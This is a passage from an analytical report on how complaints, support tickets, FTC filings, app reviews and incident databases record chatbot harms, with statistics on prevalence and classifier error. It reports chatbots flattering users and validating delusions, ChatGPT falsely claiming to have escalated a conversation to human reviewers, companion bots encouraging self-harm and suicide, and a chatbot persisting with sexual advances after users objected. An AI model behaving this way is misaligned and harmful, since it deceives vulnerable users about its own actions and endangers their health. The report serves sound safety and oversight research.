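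However, monitoring finds only what a company has decided to look for, and even a good classifier makes mistakes. A customer can report a problem nobody at the company had thought of. A parent also knows things that are not in the transcript, such as how much weight a child has lost.

### The emails to OpenAI's leaders

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails. The senders said they had been having incredible conversations with ChatGPT, and that it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. The fullest account of what followed is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

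The emails were easy to misread because the writers were happy. A system that ranked messages by anger or distress would have put them near the bottom. They got attention because the chief executive received them and asked a few colleagues to look into them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this "got it on our radar". OpenAI's own investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for self-harm or psychological distress.

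Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many versions and tested the best few on some users. Users preferred the replies of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it flattered users extravagantly and was too eager to keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway, on Friday 25 April.

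Users complained about the update immediately. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Its staff traced the fault to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

OpenAI took only two days to change a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It did this by going back to the previous version, GG, which it had released in late March. GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

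The rollback therefore dealt with the loudest complaints, which came from people who found the chatbot ridiculous. It did much less for people like those who had written to Altman in March, who took the chatbot seriously. More help for them came in August, about five months after those emails, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and the company said that an October update made it better at recognising distress. OpenAI also began searching for conversations about suicide and self-harm.

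OpenAI's main conclusion from HH was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy, which it said it was already developing. Some outside experts were astonished that it didn't have them, since its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI also received the opposite complaint from users who found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

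OpenAI could not have worked out what to do here just by counting complaints, because people who miss a chatbot's warmth can easily say so, but people who are being made ill by it may write to thank the company.

### Allan Brooks's reports to OpenAI

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had used ChatGPT for everyday questions for a couple of years, according to Michigan Public (2026). In May 2025, the month after the rollback, he asked it a question about pi that led to a discussion of mathematics and reality. Over about three weeks and 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a formula with limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. He stopped believing this with help from Google's Gemini.

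*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes the findings of Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI after four years and who studied Brooks's whole conversation with ChatGPT. When Brooks realised that the chatbot had been feeding his delusions, it told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". It later claimed that the conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". ChatGPT could not do either, but its claims were so convincing that Adler, who knew how the system worked, asked OpenAI whether it had added such a feature. The company confirmed that it had not.

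A false claim of this kind could do serious damage, because a user who thinks he has already reported a problem has little reason to report it again. Brooks did write to OpenAI's support staff himself, repeatedly, describing the psychological harm in detail and including excerpts from the conversation. Adler found that the replies, which included advice about personalisation settings, were mostly generic or irrelevant. Support did not pass the case to the company's Trust & Safety team.

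The company received the reports, and a person or an automated system answered them, so the failure seems to have been in how the reports were sorted and graded. To a support agent with a list of standard answers, "ChatGPT is behaving strangely towards me" can look like a question about settings. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Adler's advice includes staffing support teams with people trained to handle such reports.

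Automatic monitoring might have caught the problem earlier. Adler said that OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". When he ran some of these classifiers on a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, they labelled more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement. That share is so high that even a fairly simple alert would probably have flagged the conversation, although it is much easier to find a pattern in a conversation already known to have gone wrong than among hundreds of millions of users.

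OpenAI told Fortune that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved the chatbot's replies to people in distress, strengthened safeguards on sensitive topics and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions. The statement did not address how support staff had handled the customer's reports. Adler is a critic of the industry and this is one customer's case, so it cannot establish how OpenAI treats most reports. OpenAI could settle that by publishing how many such reports its support staff escalate. Adler has warned, in a passage quoted by Santa Clara University, that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company".

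### Complaints to Character.AI and Nomi

Much less is known about what happened inside Character.AI. When Kentucky sued in January 2026, the conversations in the public complaint were blacked out. The attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed an unredacted version in October. It includes a March 2025 email in which a user told Character.AI's help centre that a chatbot had turned aggressive. The user said it wrote "you are just a kid who have mental illness, good luck getting help" and told them to kill themselves, according to Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*.

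The same filing describes chatbots insulting a user who was unhappy about their appearance and recommending that they starve themselves. It also describes chatbots encouraging a user who was considering self-harm. Kentucky says the conversations took place in 2025 and that at least some of the users were children. Horwitz notes that it is unclear how the conversations came about. This matters because, on a roleplay service, a user may have asked for a cruel character, or an investigator may have been testing one.

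The email is stronger evidence than the transcripts in one respect, because it suggests a real customer was upset enough to complain. It also gives a date by which the company had been told of a dangerous reply. The important missing fact is what the company did with the report. If staff read it the same day and corrected the character, the email would be evidence of a working system.

Character.AI did not immediately respond to questions about the new filing. In January, it responded to the lawsuit by promising to "continue to defend our technology and our commitment to user safety" (WKMS, 2026). Kentucky argues that the company's filters are ineffective and react to harm instead of preventing it.

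*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that a journalist tried to reproduce the behaviour after the unredacted version came out and could not. That is mildly reassuring, since the company had added safety measures by then. But support staff who try to check a complaint face the same difficulty. The original reply may have depended on chance or on weeks of earlier messages, so a failed attempt to reproduce it is weak grounds for closing a report.

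A report may reach the company months after the problem begins, as one mother's experience in 2024 shows. Her daughter, whom the Washington Post called "R", was 11 when she began using Character.AI in June of that year. She reportedly exchanged messages with characters that depicted coercive sex, violence and suicide, became withdrawn and had panic attacks. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1498* (2026), the mother found the messages in August or September and went to the authorities. She contacted Character.AI in December, about six months after the conversations began. The database records no reply from the company.

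R was below the service's minimum age of 13, so the company could easily close the case by removing her account for breaking the rules, even though other children could still use the characters. Character.AI began removing under-18s' access to open-ended conversations in November 2025, almost a year after the mother contacted the company. By then it also faced several lawsuits and heavy publicity, so the mother's report may have had little to do with the change.

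Even that change could be temporary. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and 40 attorneys general warned the court that its restrictions on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). If one did, customers who had won a change by complaining might have to complain again.

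MIT Technology Review reported in February 2025 that a chatbot on the companion app Nomi had encouraged a user named Al Nowatzki to kill himself and had given him instructions. Nowatzki was not suicidal and was deliberately testing how far the chatbot would go. He reported the result to Nomi's maker, Glimpse AI, and suggested that the app at least show a helpline number. The company resisted the change, saying that it took suicide seriously but did not want to censor the chatbot's language and thoughts. He then tried a second Nomi character, which also encouraged suicide and later sent him reminders he had not asked for. Other users had posted similar complaints on the company's Discord forum.

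Glimpse AI argued that simple word blocks and refusals on sensitive subjects can also do harm. That is a reasonable objection to a filter that cuts off a suicidal user mid-conversation, but a poor reason not to show a helpline number, which can appear beside the reply without ending the conversation. In this case the company received the report and answered it, and the obstacle was a disagreement about what the product should do.

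### When the customer is a business

Complaints can take longer to resolve when one company runs the app and another trained the model, because the app maker receives the report but can't retrain the model.

Model makers expect some monitoring from the businesses that use their models. OpenAI's safety guidance has long advised developers to give users an easy way to report problems and to have a person read the reports. Developers can also include a user code with each message they send to OpenAI, so that OpenAI can tell them which account was responsible if it detects misuse. Anthropic's guidelines for organisations that serve minors call for age checks, content filtering and ways to monitor and report problems.

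Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 was stricter about health and required a qualified professional to review medical advice before it reached the public. But it exempted wellness advice on subjects such as sleep, stress and nutrition, which many coaching chatbots offer. Tessa's dieting tips might well have counted as wellness advice.

These rules mostly cover what a developer or its users do with the model. They don't seem to clearly require anyone to tell the model maker when the model has harmed someone, although laws may impose other reporting duties.

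A complaint can then stall, as in this invented example. A three-person company sells a coaching app built on a large company's model. A user reports that the coach told her to stop taking her antidepressant. The founders type her question into the app and get a sensible answer, so they write to the model maker. Its support team asks for the exact text that the model received, including the app's hidden instructions and everything the app had stored about her. The founders hesitate because they are not sure they may share her medical history, which is part of that text. They add a line to the instructions telling the coach not to discuss medication, and take the complaint no further.

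That line may work for this app, but neither the model maker nor the hundred other businesses using the same model will learn of the problem. If ten of them make a similar repair, each will have a record of one odd reply, and nobody will have a record of them all. The model maker could see the pattern if it accepted shortened reports with the personal details removed. It would lose some of the context it needs to find the cause, but it could still count the reports.

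OpenAI faced a case of this kind in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when Replika was using its language model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety and policy staff looked more closely at the app as its use boomed during the pandemic. Adler, who worked at OpenAI at the time, recalled that after Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users posted on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

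Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some employees thought it was too risky to let Replika use the technology, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. That rule covered the erotic messages but not the dangerous answers Krueger had found, which a model could give even in an app with no erotic content.

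## Where else are complaints recorded, and what do they show?

People who can't resolve a problem with a company can complain to a regulator, review the app or write to a support group. Two public databases also collect news reports of AI failures. These sources contain information that companies might never publish, but hardly anyone checks whether their claims are true.

| Record | Who supplies the reports | What anyone checks | What is usually missing |
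|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Members of the public and consumer groups | No routine check of each claim | The conversation and, in public copies, the person's name |
| App-store reviews | Users of the app | Researchers check whether a review fits their category | Nearly all the context |
| Human Line Project | Users who say a chatbot harmed them, and people close to them | Clinicians code the accounts but cannot confirm a diagnosis | Medical records and the conversation |
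| AI Incident Database | Volunteers, who mostly send in news articles | Editors check that the event fits the definition | Cases that nobody published |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software that gathers news stories | A language model classifies the stories | Cases that nobody published, and a reliable count of the rest |

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

In March 2025 a woman in Utah told the FTC, the main US consumer-protection agency, that her son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication. She had not complained to OpenAI because she could not find a phone number for the company. Her complaint appears in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, an article based on a public records request for a year of complaints about ChatGPT.

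The FTC keeps such complaints in Consumer Sentinel, a database it shares with other law-enforcement agencies. According to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, the agency does not respond to each complaint, but uses them to choose what to investigate and to warn the public about fraud. This may be a good way to catch people who run fake websites, but it was unlikely to get her son help.

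Gizmodo received 93 complaints. Some were about subscriptions that were hard to cancel or scams by fake ChatGPT sites, and in one, someone blamed ChatGPT's feeding advice for making a puppy sick. The article prints eight complaints, dated February to July 2025 and mostly about mental health, but does not give the number of mental-health complaints among the 93. The FTC had removed personal details, so the journalists could not verify the complaints.

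The dates of complaints are also doubtful. Gizmodo lists one complaint, from a user who accused OpenAI of stealing their "soulprint", under July 2025. But the user wrote that they had subscribed on 9 April and that everything had happened in about two and a half weeks, which suggests late April. A researcher who relied on the July date could attribute the complaint to the wrong version of ChatGPT.

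A complaint from Pennsylvania shows that an unverified account can be useful. A user with dangerously high blood pressure wrote that, between 3 and 5 April 2025, ChatGPT repeatedly claimed to have alerted human support staff and said that help was coming. Neither claim was true. ChatGPT made a similar false claim to Allan Brooks the following month, which a former OpenAI researcher confirmed from the transcript. The Pennsylvania complaint proves little by itself, but it is specific enough that OpenAI could have searched for similar messages. Another complainant's evidence was much weaker because it included ChatGPT's supposed admission that it was programmed to deceive people.

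FedScoop obtained about 200 complaints about AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, through a separate request to the FTC. A few people had confused xAI with cryptocurrency services. Others were distressed that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, including one who reported uncontrollable shaking and said a psychiatrist had to adjust their medication. The FTC therefore has complaints about the harm of losing a chatbot as well as the harm of becoming attached to one. Both sets of complaints come from the FTC and may overlap, so adding 93 to 200 could count some twice.

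Campaign groups also send the FTC documents called complaints, but these are closer to legal briefs. In January 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) and two youth and technology groups asked the FTC to investigate Replika, saying its designs deceived users into unhealthy attachments. The Consumer Federation of America and its allies complained about characters posing as therapists on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. They sent their complaint to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental-health licensing boards of all 50 states. Such a filing may draw on many users' experiences or on the group's own tests, so it makes no sense to count it as one customer's complaint.

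### What Replika's reviewers complained about

App reviews are short and anonymous, but there are enough of them to show changes over time. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) draws on 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the US Google Play Store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. The researchers removed very short reviews, which lacked context, and long ones, which would have cost more to classify with a language model. Software then picked out 35,105 negative reviews, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo identified 1,040 of them as complaints of sexual harassment. Two researchers read all 1,040 and rejected 240, which left 800.

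That is about 0.5% of the reviews collected, and probably an undercount. The researchers checked every review the model selected, but apart from a test sample of 500, they did not check the rest. Removing long reviews may also have excluded some of the most serious complaints, since people with a lot to report tend to write more.

In 177 of the 800 reviews (22.1%), users described a chatbot that kept making sexual advances after they objected. In 106, users described unwanted photo exchanges, including requests for their own pictures. Another 93 complained that the chatbot started a romantic or sexual conversation and then advertised a subscription. In 85, safety features had failed. One user had chosen the "brother" setting to stop the chatbot from flirting, but it still flirted. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors. In 317 reviews (39.6%), the descriptions were too vague for the researchers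 to work out what had happened.

The trend over time is more informative than the total. Harassment complaints rose around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies. They peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews in December 2022, when the company extended erotic selfies to male avatars. The study gives the date of the peak as December 2023, but its data end two months before that, and its timeline shows that the peak was in 2022. Complaints fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. Complaints followed these changes so closely that many of them probably had a real cause in the product, even though nobody can check any single review.

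### The 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project

The Human Line Project, the support group mentioned earlier, has the most detailed collection of complaints. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that Etienne Brisson, who runs the group, had watched his uncle become convinced that an AI companion could love. He recognised the same pattern when he met Brooks on Reddit. People come to the group mainly for help. One man told Futurism that talking to someone else who had been through it was "incredibly validating".

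The group also has an online form for reporting harm. In September 2026, researchers at King's College London published the first clinical analysis of the responses, *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026). They started with 237 responses received between August 2025 and February 2026, then removed duplicates and those with too little detail. This left 95 first-hand accounts from users and 90 second-hand accounts, mostly from relatives and partners. Pairs of clinicians then coded each account for symptoms, the chatbot's behaviour and what happened to the user.

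They judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 accounts (55.1%), and that the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs in 50 of those (49.0%). Grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission, were more common than persecutory ones. In nearly half of the 102 accounts, the user believed that the AI was conscious. Of all 185 accounts, 105 described isolation, 61 a relationship breakdown, 39 a hospital admission and 31 the loss of a job. Four second-hand accounts described deaths by suicide.

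Companionship was narrowly the most common reason for using the chatbot. The raters coded it in 37 accounts, compared with 36 for creativity or leisure and 34 for emotional support. Among users' own accounts, creativity and leisure were slightly more common. These counts don't show that most of these people had gone looking for a companion.

The raters often disagreed about whether an account described a delusion. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

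κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of accounts on which the raters agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For delusions, the raters agreed on 70.8% of accounts and kappa was 0.52, which implies they would have agreed on about 39% by chance. Morrin decided the roughly 54 accounts on which they disagreed. Some of these disagreements may have been minor, for example between "present" and "possibly mentioned", but the 55.1% could have been noticeably different if someone else had settled them. Kappa was also 0.52 for whether the chatbot had validated a belief, which is unsurprising because the raters read short descriptions, not the conversations.

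The first-hand and second-hand accounts differ so much that averages of the two can be misleading.

| What the account described | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| User under 18 | 12.6% | 1.1% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
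| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

This is partly because users and relatives can see different things. A wife may know that her husband has stopped seeing his friends but never have read what the chatbot wrote to him. The husband has read it, but if he still believes it, he will not describe his belief as a delusion or fill in a form about harm. Only second-hand accounts could describe deaths by suicide.

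The form also had a direct question for relatives about whether the person had isolated themselves, which would have reminded them to mention it. It had no question for them about earlier diagnoses, so the 8.9% is no evidence that this group had been healthier.

The two groups of accounts also mostly concern different kinds of people. The median age was 30 in first-hand accounts and 38 in second-hand ones. Thirteen of the 95 users named Character.AI, compared with two of the 90 relatives and friends. The researchers suggest that relatives may also write only about the most alarming cases. However, the rates of hospital admission were almost the same, and both users and relatives would usually know about and remember an admission. This suggests that differences in severity explain only part of the gap.

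Morrin and colleagues also looked at when the harm began. In most of the 86 accounts that included this, it began between April and September 2025. OpenAI's notoriously flattering update, released in April, is an obvious possible cause. The timing could also reflect growth in the number of people using chatbots, or the form's opening in August 2025, since people who had recently become ill were probably the most likely to find it. The relatives' form did not ask which version of a chatbot the person had used, so the accounts cannot show whether the update was responsible. The researchers call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and make no claim about cause or prevalence.

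### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incident monitor both depend on published stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps a harm has to pass through before it appears in either one. Somebody has to notice it, blame it on AI, keep a record and tell someone else. The story then has to be found and judged to fit the database. A dramatic death in an English-speaking country is likely to pass all of these steps, but if a teenager slowly stops seeing friends, probably nobody will notice or blame it on AI.

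The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents when the researchers checked. It relies on volunteers, and 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so its contents partly reflect what a small group of people happens to read. Human editors review each submission, but an "incident" can be almost any size. On the database's *Vulnerable chatbot users* page, the death of one 16-year-old counts as one incident, and so does OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users a week show signs of a crisis.

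The OECD monitor is much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. Its software groups news articles about the same event, but only within a four-day window, so a follow-up article a week later can become a new incident. It also groups articles that do not belong together. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* combines lawsuit coverage, opinion pieces and an article about how often ChatGPT agrees with people in a single entry. It includes the same fact-check twice because two local television stations published it. The automatic explanation of why the entry counts as an incident discusses conspiracy theories and eating disorders but does not mention suicide. OECD's *AI Chatbots Facilitate Violence and Harm, Raise Mental Health and Safety Concerns* similarly combines coverage of chatbots helping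 to plan attacks with coverage of bad medical advice.

### How reports can rise when harm does not

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to establish any trend.

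In the AI Incident Database, matching entries rose from 2 to 12, but software estimated that the 2025 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two entries, the OpenAI estimate and the inaccurate summary of Graphika's count of harmful characters. The researchers argue that such databases can still provide a minimum figure for most kinds of harm. That seems reasonable only after someone has read the entries and removed the composites.

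Lawsuits can multiply reports too. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found 71 news articles about psychiatric harm linked to chatbots, published between September 2025 and January 2026, but they described only 36 different cases. The researchers recorded whether there was legal action for 45 of the articles, and 42 of those mentioned a lawsuit. A lawsuit gives journalists named people, a clear story and often chat logs, and every new hearing gives them a reason to write about the case again, even if the death happened a year or more earlier.

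The study's summary lists suicide as the outcome in "35/61" cases, but the researchers counted articles, not deaths. Only one of the 61 articles relied mainly on police or medical documents, and only four of the 71 mentioned another possible explanation for what happened.

Publicity can also increase the number of true reports by making people more willing to report their own experiences. Suppose that chatbots seriously harm 1,000 people a month and 1 in 100 of them reports it, which makes 10 reports. People then learn from a well-publicised lawsuit that such harm exists and where to complain, and 1 in 20 now reports it. The number of reports rises to 50, although the harm has not changed. If a safety update had halved the number of people harmed in the same month, there would still be 25 reports, and the chatbots would seem more dangerous even though they had become safer.

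Publicity doesn't explain every rise in complaints. Harassment complaints about Replika peaked just before the press began covering the story, so news coverage is a poor explanation for that peak.

### What chatbots could borrow from drug safety

Medicine has long used unverified reports. Under Britain's Yellow Card scheme, doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it. Regulators look for unusual patterns in the reports, then use other evidence, such as medical records, to find out whether the drug is responsible. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, proposes a similar central platform where users, teachers and therapists could flag harm. Drugs usually start being monitored this way when a regulator approves them. As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised no AI chatbot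 for mental health, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* briefing from GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress.

One common method of finding patterns is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares how often a problem appears among reports about one product with how often it appears among reports about all the others:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

For a chatbot, *a* would be the number of reports about it that mention delusions, *b* the number that do not, and *c* and *d* the same counts for all other chatbots combined. If 40 of 200 reports about one app mention delusions, compared with 100 of 2,000 reports about the rest, the ratio is 20% divided by 5%, or 4, which would be a safety signal.

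The ratio can be calculated without knowing how many people use each product, but it is easy to distort. A newspaper story about delusions on that app would attract more reports of them and raise the ratio. A billing error could lower it. If 600 customers reported being overcharged, only 40 of 800 reports would mention delusions, the ratio would fall to 1, and the signal would disappear.

A reporting scheme for chatbots would need a standard form, with the same questions for users and relatives. It should cover age, earlier illness, hours of use and other possible causes, such as drugs or a bereavement. It should also record when the harm happened and when the person reported it. If reports increase after a lawsuit and most describe events from the previous year, publicity is a likely reason for the increase.

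The form would also need to identify the version of the model. OpenAI changed GPT-4o substantially in the spring of 2025 without changing its name, whereas a medicine keeps the same ingredients and has a batch number on the box. Users cannot be expected to know which version they used, so the app would have to add it to the report automatically, along with the instructions for any character.

Chatbot investigators could have an advantage over drug regulators because a user may have every message, while a patient has no complete record of what a drug did in their body. But people often destroy this evidence. A bereaved parent told the FTC that ChatGPT had admitted to making an appalling joke during a conversation about their son's death. The parent immediately deleted every conversation and the app, keeping only screenshots. Transcripts also contain very private information, sometimes about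 other people, so a scheme that collected them would need strict rules about who could read them.

Removing duplicates is hard because one person may complain to the FTC, write to a support group, talk to a journalist and then sue. The Human Line Project removed names before it shared its accounts. This protected people's privacy, but outsiders cannot tell whether the four suicides it reported are among those in the news. Most of the people whose chat logs Mehta and colleagues studied were members of the same group, so the study's findings may partly describe the same people. A central scheme could give each case a confidential code so that staff could match reports without publishing names.

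Finally, investigators would need to know how much people use each product. ChatGPT appears in 68.1% of the Human Line Project accounts and Character.AI in 8.1%, but ChatGPT also has far more users, so these figures alone cannot show which is more dangerous per hour of use.

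## How common are these problems?

Estimating the rate of harm from complaints requires knowing how many people use each chatbot and what share of the people it harms complain. Companies have published a little about how many people use their chatbots, but nothing about the share of harmed users who complain. They have also published estimates of how many users appear to be in distress, which newspapers and campaigners often quote as if they were counts of people harmed.

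### Users, conversations, replies and injuries

There are four ways to measure how common these problems are, and the four measures can change independently, as three invented users show. A man spends a week considering suicide and tells a chatbot about it. A woman is just as ill as he is but only asks the chatbot for recipes. A healthy teenager develops an eating disorder after a diet-coaching chatbot praises her for skipping meals.

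| What someone might count | The man | The woman | The teenager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in crisis at the start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conversations showing a crisis | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous replies | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Resulting injuries | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A company that searched its conversations for signs of suicidal intent would find only the man, who came to no harm. It would miss the woman because she didn't mention her illness, and the teenager because she wasn't ill when she started. If the woman later hurt herself, the chatbot would have had nothing to do with it, even though she had used one.

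### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The most widely quoted figures are from OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which gives percentages but no user total. The head counts below are those percentages of 800 million, the number of weekly ChatGPT users Sam Altman gave earlier that month.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Head count at 800 million | Share of messages |
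|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (broader definition) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups overlap, so adding up the company's estimates would count some people twice. The estimates imply that between 1.2 million and about 3 million people a week were in at least one group.

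The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Such conversations are a very small proportion of the total, and OpenAI calls them "extremely rare". But *How People Use ChatGPT*, a paper by OpenAI staff and outside economists, reports that users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and 0.05% of that is about 9 million.

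To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to recognizing each kind of conversation, had clinicians review them, and then used an automated system to flag conversations that seemed to match. OpenAI calls these cases "possible" or "potential" because the system can't tell who is typing. A novelist writing a suicide note or a nurse asking about a patient might resemble a person in danger. For emotional attachment, OpenAI was looking for people whose bond with ChatGPT came at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations, which would be hard for a stranger to judge from a few messages.

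The system also misses people who only hint. In a May 2026 update on its safety work, OpenAI acknowledged that signs of risk can be spread over many messages or "buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". The 0.15% figure counts only people whose signs were explicit, so it could be too low, though the novelists could also make it too high.

OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. In October 2026 it released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, as Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, but the October 2025 shares still seem to be the latest for users as a whole. Multiplying them by a newer user total would produce a number that looks current but relies on year-old shares that predate several model changes.

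### Comparing ChatGPT's users with everyone else

In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, 5.0% of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, and 1.4% said they had made a plan. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% covers a week rather than a year, so the difference doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are much less suicidal than other people.

Converting the yearly figure to a weekly one depends on how long suicidal thoughts last. If each of the 1.4% of adults who made a plan during the year did so in a single week, about 0.03% of adults (1.4% ÷ 52) would be planning suicide in an average week. The weekly share would be higher if plans lasted longer.

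| Weeks of the year affected, per person | Share of adults with serious thoughts in an average week | Share with a plan in an average week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 0.38% | 0.11% |
| 13 | 1.25% | 0.35% |
| 52 | 5.0% | 1.4% |

OpenAI's 0.15% is closest in meaning to the last column. It is about what we would expect if ChatGPT's users made suicide plans as often as American adults do, each person who made a plan spent five or six weeks of the year planning, and every one of them told ChatGPT about it in each of those weeks. The last condition is certainly false, so either ChatGPT's users are somewhat more suicidal than average, or the planning lasts longer than that, or OpenAI's definition is looser than the survey's, or its system flags a lot of people by mistake. The two populations also differ, since ChatGPT's users live all over the world and include teenagers, while the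 survey covered American adults.

The comparison therefore rules out very little. It gives no reason to think that ChatGPT attracts an unusual number of suicidal people, and it cannot show whether ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. The causal studies described earlier address that question.

Converting a weekly figure to a yearly one is just as uncertain. If the same 1.2 million people appeared in OpenAI's figures every week, the total for the year would be 1.2 million. If different people appeared each week, it would be about 62 million. The true total must be somewhere in between, and OpenAI could easily narrow the range by counting the users it flagged at least once in twelve months.

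### How small errors distort a small share

When the thing a classifier is looking for is rare, most of its alerts can be wrong even if the classifier is good. The share of alerts that are right, called precision, is

precision = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

where *p* is the base rate, *s* is the share of true cases that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake.

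If 0.15% of a million users were in crisis, that would be 1,500 people. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other 998,500 users would produce 1,350 correct alerts and 9,985 false ones. About 12% of its 11,335 alerts would be correct.

For a service with 800 million weekly users, that would mean roughly 9 million alerts a week, 8 million of them false. If each took five minutes to review, the company would need about 21,600 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the group that reads troubling ChatGPT messages as "tiny" and unable to keep up.

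A company can improve on this by running a second, more careful check on whatever the first one flags. If the second check kept 90% of the true cases and threw out 95% of the false ones, about 71% of the remaining alerts would be right. But the two checks together would miss 228,000 people in crisis each week, compared with 120,000 for the first check alone. The calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both might well wrongly flag a convincing scene from a novel.

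The same arithmetic affects the published estimates. In a footnote, OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the true cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. OpenAI doesn't give the system's error rates in the post, or say whether it corrected the shares for them. The classifier in the example would have flagged 1.13% of users, over seven times the true share. OpenAI's system must therefore raise far fewer false alarms than that classifier, unless the company adjusted the result.

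Even a much better classifier leaves a lot of doubt. The true share can be recovered from the flagged share with

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

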